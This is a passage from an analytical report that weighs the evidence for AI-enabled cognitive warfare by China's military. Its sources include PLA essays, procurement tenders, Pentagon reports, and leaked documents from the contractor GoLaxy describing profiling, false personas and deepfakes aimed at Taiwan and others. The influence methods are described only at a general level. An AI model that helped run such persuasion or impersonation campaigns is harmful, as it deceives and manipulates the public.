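Most requests in the data set have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They say they do not know whether the PLA adopted the results or how well the systems perform. Their caution here is more persuasive than their forecast that AI "seems poised to supercharge" the PLA's cognitive operations.

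The notices are a different kind of evidence from the writings that RAND studied, so their agreement is more meaningful. The interpretations are less independent than the evidence, because Probasco and colleagues take their definition of the cognitive domain from the 2023 RAND report, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave them feedback on their own report.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, write that the PLA is adopting commercial language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cheung analysed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025, and dozens explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation article. These are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which carries around 25,000 a day. Reuters, in a story run by the Taipei Times, could not verify all of the tenders. Cheung and Lau also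 mention pilot projects under way, which are stronger evidence of adoption than tenders. But the PLA experts they cite want to use DeepSeek throughout command, communications, intelligence and surveillance, which covers much more than persuasion.

### Which obstacles have eased

Chinese authors have been frank about what holds the PLA back. CSET's "roadblocks" study reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which defence experts described technical problems with military AI in general. The 2023 RAND report collects similar complaints about psychological warfare. Both describe a period when Chinese language models were far weaker. By December 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public closed models, as Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

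The shortage of language skills, which the Pentagon also noted, has eased most. Liang Xiaobo, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, has published at least ten articles about the shortage since 2013. In 2019 Liang predicted that AI would make up for it by translating, modelling foreign cultures and imitating real people's voices. Much of this has come true. Beauchamp-Mustafaga cautioned that good translation was not enough, citing the generally poor results of China's covert propaganda during the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Current models can also handle a good deal of foreign slang and politics, so that limit has eased too. Someone in the unit still has to judge whether a message suits its audience.

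In 2018 a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that the PLA could not yet model actions in the cognitive domain. Simulation is easier now that a language model can convincingly imitate a Taiwanese voter or an American officer, but it is not clear that it is accurate. Planners would still need results from real people to know whether the imitation predicts how they behave.

Access to data has probably improved least. Chinese hackers have taken huge amounts of personal information, including from the credit agency Equifax in a 2017 breach that the FBI attributed to PLA members. But PLA authors complain that departments keep their data in "information islands", which two of them blamed in 2016 on competing interests and security rules. A better model would not make departments share their files. A Chinese newspaper did report that a 2012 exercise used a psychological warfare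 database listing enemy commanders' weaknesses, which suggests some progress.

Probasco and colleagues also found PLA requests for advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses procurement documents to argue for restricting their supply. Chip shortages matter less for CDO than for training new models, because writing posts and cloning voices takes comparatively little computing power.

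Liao Dongsheng, one of the PLA's leading researchers on psychological warfare, published an article on "advanced technologies" in 2021 that dealt mostly with radio, television and print, including leaflets printed aboard aircraft in flight. Beauchamp-Mustafaga suspected a generational gap, in which younger researchers' ideas might not be adopted until their seniors left. Commercial AI may have changed some minds since then, and the DeepSeek tenders suggest that at least parts of the PLA are already pursuing it.

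## Whether stated intent and observed operations show a working capability

Assessments that the PLA's capability is growing largely infer what it can do from what its officers write. Those writings record ambitions, debates and bids for money or promotion, so the assessments do not establish that the PLA has a working capability.

US assessments of PLA cognitive domain operations rely mostly on published PLA writing. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, so researchers depend on what its authors publish. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND were still using such sources in March 2026, when they reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. The main exceptions are CSET's procurement research and whatever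 secret intelligence informs the Pentagon's reports.

PLA authors can have a motive to exaggerate, such as winning a bigger AI budget, but many are less boastful than this suggests. Some 2023 essays in *PLA Daily* warned that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data, and that an enemy might contaminate the data. Authors interested only in funding would probably have left out these warnings. This candour makes the essays better evidence of the PLA's internal debate, but they don't show which tools the PLA has.

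The conclusion follows, but it is narrow. Weak evidence for a working capability does not show that the PLA lacks one, particularly when secrecy would hide the best proof.

Several critics make parts of this argument. In CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy complain that most analyses of military AI, particularly those of the PLA, focus more on "future aspirations" than on present capabilities. Dahm's doubts about the Strategic Support Force's role in psychological operations support it too. Neither work makes the full case against assessments of CDO, since one concerns military AI in general and the other a single force.

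### How a 2019 proposal became a forecast

Personnel at Base 311 proposed letting software write posts and run false identities, and the proposal shows how a suggestion can come to sound more certain as others repeat it. In its 2021 report, the US Department of Defense fairly described the proposal, writing that PLA personnel had "suggested training AI algorithms to autonomously create content" and coordinate fake accounts. But the department used it to support a forecast that the PLA "will likely continue to develop" its digital influence capabilities with AI, and the chapter's key takeaways include only the forecast.

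The 2022 edition describes what is probably the same proposal. This time the US Department of Defense wrote that a PLA researcher had suggested using AI to run "its bot network on social media". The word "its" implies that the PLA already had such a network, but the passage gives no evidence of one. The department added that AI could make the PLA's posts more plausible and better targeted "if the PLA is successful" in adopting it.

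Newspaper coverage made the department's assessments sound more certain. The Washington Times (2022) reported that AI "will be used by the PLA" to run bots, although it quoted the department's condition in the next paragraph. A year earlier, The Washington Times (2021) had written that the PLA was "preparing to use" deepfakes, when the department had said only that the PLA had expressed interest in researching what deepfakes would require. None of these accounts adds evidence that anyone had built the software.

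In testimony to Congress in February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga made the more careful claim that the PLA was "currently capable of adopting generative AI if it so chooses". The example was Li Bicheng, a PLA-affiliated researcher who was still writing about automatically generated posts in 2023, according to The Washington Times (2024). Li's work is good evidence that the PLA can call on people who understand the technology. It doesn't show whether a unit had adopted generative AI, and the phrase "if it so chooses" leaves that open.

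AI agents can now write posts, manage accounts and choose when to publish, so a competent team could build the technical part of the 2019 proposal from commercial models. The PLA's silence about building such a system is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it was in 2019.

### Takagi's second look

Takagi has become more cautious since arguing in a 2022 article that China hoped to win Taiwan through human cognition. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (March 2026), Takagi judges that the most ambitious ideas, intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical". Takagi thinks that China has advanced significantly, but mainly in practical uses of AI, and that PLA authors discuss CDO mostly as mass persuasion.

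Takagi based this on *PLA Daily* essays from 2023 and 2024. The 2023 counts appear in an earlier study, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), which covers all of the about 370 essays on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned military AI. Takagi counted 40 essays on AI in military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on CDO and 10 on situational awareness (knowing what is happening on the battlefield).

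CDO therefore featured in about one in nine of the essays that mentioned AI, which supports the view that it is a secondary interest. But more essays covered CDO than situational awareness in 2023, which fits less well with Takagi's 2026 description of situational awareness as one of the dominant applications. The balance may have changed in 2024.

Critics fault the more alarming assessments for inferring capabilities from what the PLA publishes. Takagi's method has a similar weakness, because a shortage of essays can't show that the PLA lacks a tool. A unit with a working system for manipulating foreign leaders would be unlikely to describe it in *PLA Daily*. Takagi's evidence is best read as a guide to what the PLA's official newspaper encouraged officers to think about.

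The 2025 study compares CDO with strategic bombing. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet argued that bombing could terrorise civilians until their country gave up. Air forces did bomb cities in the Second World War, but Takagi notes that no country surrendered solely because of strategic bombing. CDO is also meant to overcome an enemy's will, and the PLA could build all the tools its writers describe without achieving that.

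### How far the replies go

Analysts who rely on PLA writings can argue that a closed military leaves them few alternatives. That is a good reason to read the writings closely, but it does not make them stronger evidence of capability. CSET claims only that such material can help analysts sense how China is thinking.

Restricted journals are better evidence of intent because they aren't written to frighten foreigners. That makes the *Military Art* plan for incapacitating a large city hard to dismiss as a bluff. But officers also compete for funds and attention inside the PLA, so they may still have reason to exaggerate.

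Procurement notices are stronger evidence of intent than PLA writings, because a unit that advertises for a supplier has at least decided that it may spend money. Probasco and colleagues describe the notices as "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities, including cognitive ones. An officer who specifies the functions of a deepfake system has thought harder about using it than someone who writes an essay on the subject. But a notice shows only that the PLA wants a capability, so observed operations are needed to show that it can use one.

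### Who ran the operations

Spamouflage is a long-running network of fake accounts that researchers also call Dragonbridge. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) reports that it and similar Chinese networks have tried to discredit protesters in Hong Kong, harass dissidents and manipulate Taiwanese elections. The US Department of War links Spamouflage to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), from the Washington think tank SCSP, notes that the US Justice Department has also linked that ministry to campaigns against dissidents abroad and the American government. Spamouflage is therefore poor evidence of what the PLA can do, though it is good evidence of the Chinese state's activities.

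The table sets out whom the Pentagon connects with each of the main operations in its 2021 and 2025 editions.

| Operation | Whom the Pentagon names | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign to sway Taiwan's 2018 election | Strategic Support Force personnel | "may have conducted" |
| False accounts during Joint Sword, 2024 | "China-based" accounts | Stated as fact, with no agency named |
| Leaflets dropped on Kinmen, 2024 | Nobody | Stated as fact |
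| Spamouflage | Network "with links to" the Ministry of Public Security | "almost certainly" used fake accounts |
| Fake news outlets in Europe, 2024 | Chinese public relations firms | "almost certainly" |

The Pentagon is least sure about the only operation in the table that it attributes to a PLA force. In 2021 it wrote that Strategic Support Force personnel "may have" run a covert social media campaign for candidates friendly to Beijing in 2018. It gave no source and did not describe the accounts or their posts. The suspicion is plausible because Base 311 was then part of that force, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* quotes a 2013 study that placed the base at the forefront of propaganda and psychological operations against Taiwan. But the base's mission does not show that it ran this campaign.

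RAND has since been more confident about the PLA's activity in general. A 2024 RAND report concluded that the PLA had been manipulating social media since at least 2018, according to The Washington Times. That finding makes it harder to argue that the PLA had only written about such operations, but it leaves their scale, quality and use of AI unclear.

The Joint Sword exercises are the closest public link between influence activity and a PLA operation. The PLA held them in May and October 2024, after speeches by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and practised a blockade of the island. The US Department of War reports that during both exercises, official and fake Chinese accounts exaggerated the PLA's strength and claimed that the United States and Japan would not help Taiwan. Drones dropped leaflets on Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island close to the Chinese coast, warning people not to resist.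 The China Coast Guard released an image of a red heart around Taiwan on the day its ships encircled the island.

This is what CDO should look like on a small scale, with messages timed to exploit the visible presence of ships and aircraft. The timing suggests that someone coordinated the messages with the military plan. But the department does not identify who ran the accounts or flew the drones. It could have been the police, a contractor or a PLA unit. The department's report also describes the false accounts as impersonating Taiwanese citizens in one passage and Taiwanese officials in another.

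The same report also contains evidence of limits. China reportedly used cyber operations during the October exercise but did not penetrate the Taiwanese military's internet systems. The department judges that the PLA's cyber and other "non-kinetic" forces, which fight without physical destruction, are probably still dealing with organisational problems after the Strategic Support Force's dissolution. Since CDO relies partly on cyber operations, both are evidence against a mature capability in 2024.

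Attribution matters less to a Taiwanese reader, who sees the same false post whoever wrote it. The department also states that Beijing directs the PLA, intelligence services, foreign ministry, state media and others towards common goals. In a war, the police might let the PLA use their accounts and staff. That would give the PLA a capability it had not built itself, but only if the agencies could work together quickly. Their parallel activity during Joint Sword is weak evidence that they can.

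### What AI added

Chinese operators had built large networks before they relied much on AI. *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) discusses a network that Meta, Facebook's owner, removed in 2023. More than half a million users followed at least one of its fake accounts. Its operators bought about $3,000 of advertisements and used click farms in Vietnam and Brazil, where workers inflate an account's popularity. Humans appeared to run the whole effort.

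By January 2025, AI had a visible role in observed operations. The US Department of War writes that Spamouflage "almost certainly" spread AI-generated content to attack organisations in Europe that Beijing considers hostile, undermine trust between the United States and Japan, and support China's claims in the South China Sea. In August 2024, its accounts promoted a deepfake that appeared to show the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., with illicit drugs. These cases show that AI-made propaganda is no longer theoretical, but they involve the easiest task that PLA authors want AI to do, since making a video requires no profile of its viewers.

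The leaked files of the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system closer to the full ambition of cognitive domain operations. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its documents and published them in the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. In a discussion with Lawfare, the Vanderbilt researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson described the system in the files, called "GoPro", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates false personas. The Record reports that the company designed personas for individual targets, whereas older campaigns had aimed at broad groups such as retirees in Florida.

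Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found that the company's Taiwan database holds profiles of 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the registration records came from closed databases. The files also cover 75 political parties, more than 13,000 religious organisations and nearly 24,000 civic associations. PLA authors have complained for years that they can't get data held by other departments. A contractor with records on almost the whole population would remove much of that obstacle for any agency that hired it.

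Evidence that the company used the system is less solid. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) states that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169* says the leaked files reportedly show the company monitoring 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to help blunt criticism of Hong Kong's national security law. The Taipei Times relayed a Japanese newspaper's finding that the documents also indicate propaganda aimed at Taiwan's 2026 local and 2028 presidential elections. Tracking accounts and preparing for an election do not show that the company published messages that voters read.

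GoLaxy denies building a bot network or working on any election, and says its products rely mainly on open-source data. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Doublethink Lab's account of the household records. After The New York Times contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from its website, according to the newspaper's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. This makes the denial less convincing. But the documents apparently came from an employee angry about pay and conditions, and the newspaper could not tell whether the technology does everything promised.

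Commercial incentives are another reason to treat these claims with care. *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) points to the sales targets and competitive bids behind such leaks. A contractor may exaggerate in a presentation, as a PLA researcher may in an article, to attract funding. The database is better evidence than the claims about persuasion because outside analysts could examine its contents.

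The evidence linking the company to the PLA is also weak. The Vanderbilt researchers said the documents indicate work with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, though Defense One found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. If the PLA were a client, it could get profiling, content and account management from one supplier. Proving a PLA capability would require identifying the unit, the service it received and an operation in which it used that service.

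### Whether anyone changed their mind

Counts of accounts are the most common measure of these operations, and they vary widely. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, 62 per cent more than a year earlier. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on that platform alone, and the German Marshall Fund repeats this figure without vouching for it. The two figures measure different things, and a rise in either could come from more activity, better detection or replacement of deleted accounts.

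Takagi reasonably cites the bureau's report of a sharp increase in disinformation and bot activity as a sign of continued Chinese effort. But the increase does not measure influence, because cheap software lets an operator publish more posts even if nobody reads them.

Evidence about audiences suggests less success. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino concluded that the network Meta removed had "marginal real-world results", despite its half a million followers. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, likewise reports in *Spamouflage* that the operators got poor results and were unable to engage Americans. These judgements give good reason to doubt that size brings influence, but they mostly concern foreign audiences that Chinese operators understood badly. Better language models may help more with those audiences than in Taiwan, where operators already share a language with their targets.

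Election results can't show whether such operations work either. The GoLaxy documents describe work on Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, which Lai won even though Beijing regards his policies as an obstacle to unification. He could have won whether the operation failed completely or cut his lead by a few points.

These findings are also hard to apply to a war. People who can ignore a false post about American abandonment when the shops are full may take it more seriously when ships surround the island. The Joint Sword exercises briefly imitated those conditions, but the US Department of War describes the content of the false accounts and leaflets without measuring how Taiwanese people responded. It judges that a coercive campaign short of war would depend heavily on Taiwan's will to resist and on outside support. It also considers such a campaign less decisive than a direct attack, which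 helps explain why Beijing continues to prepare for a landing.
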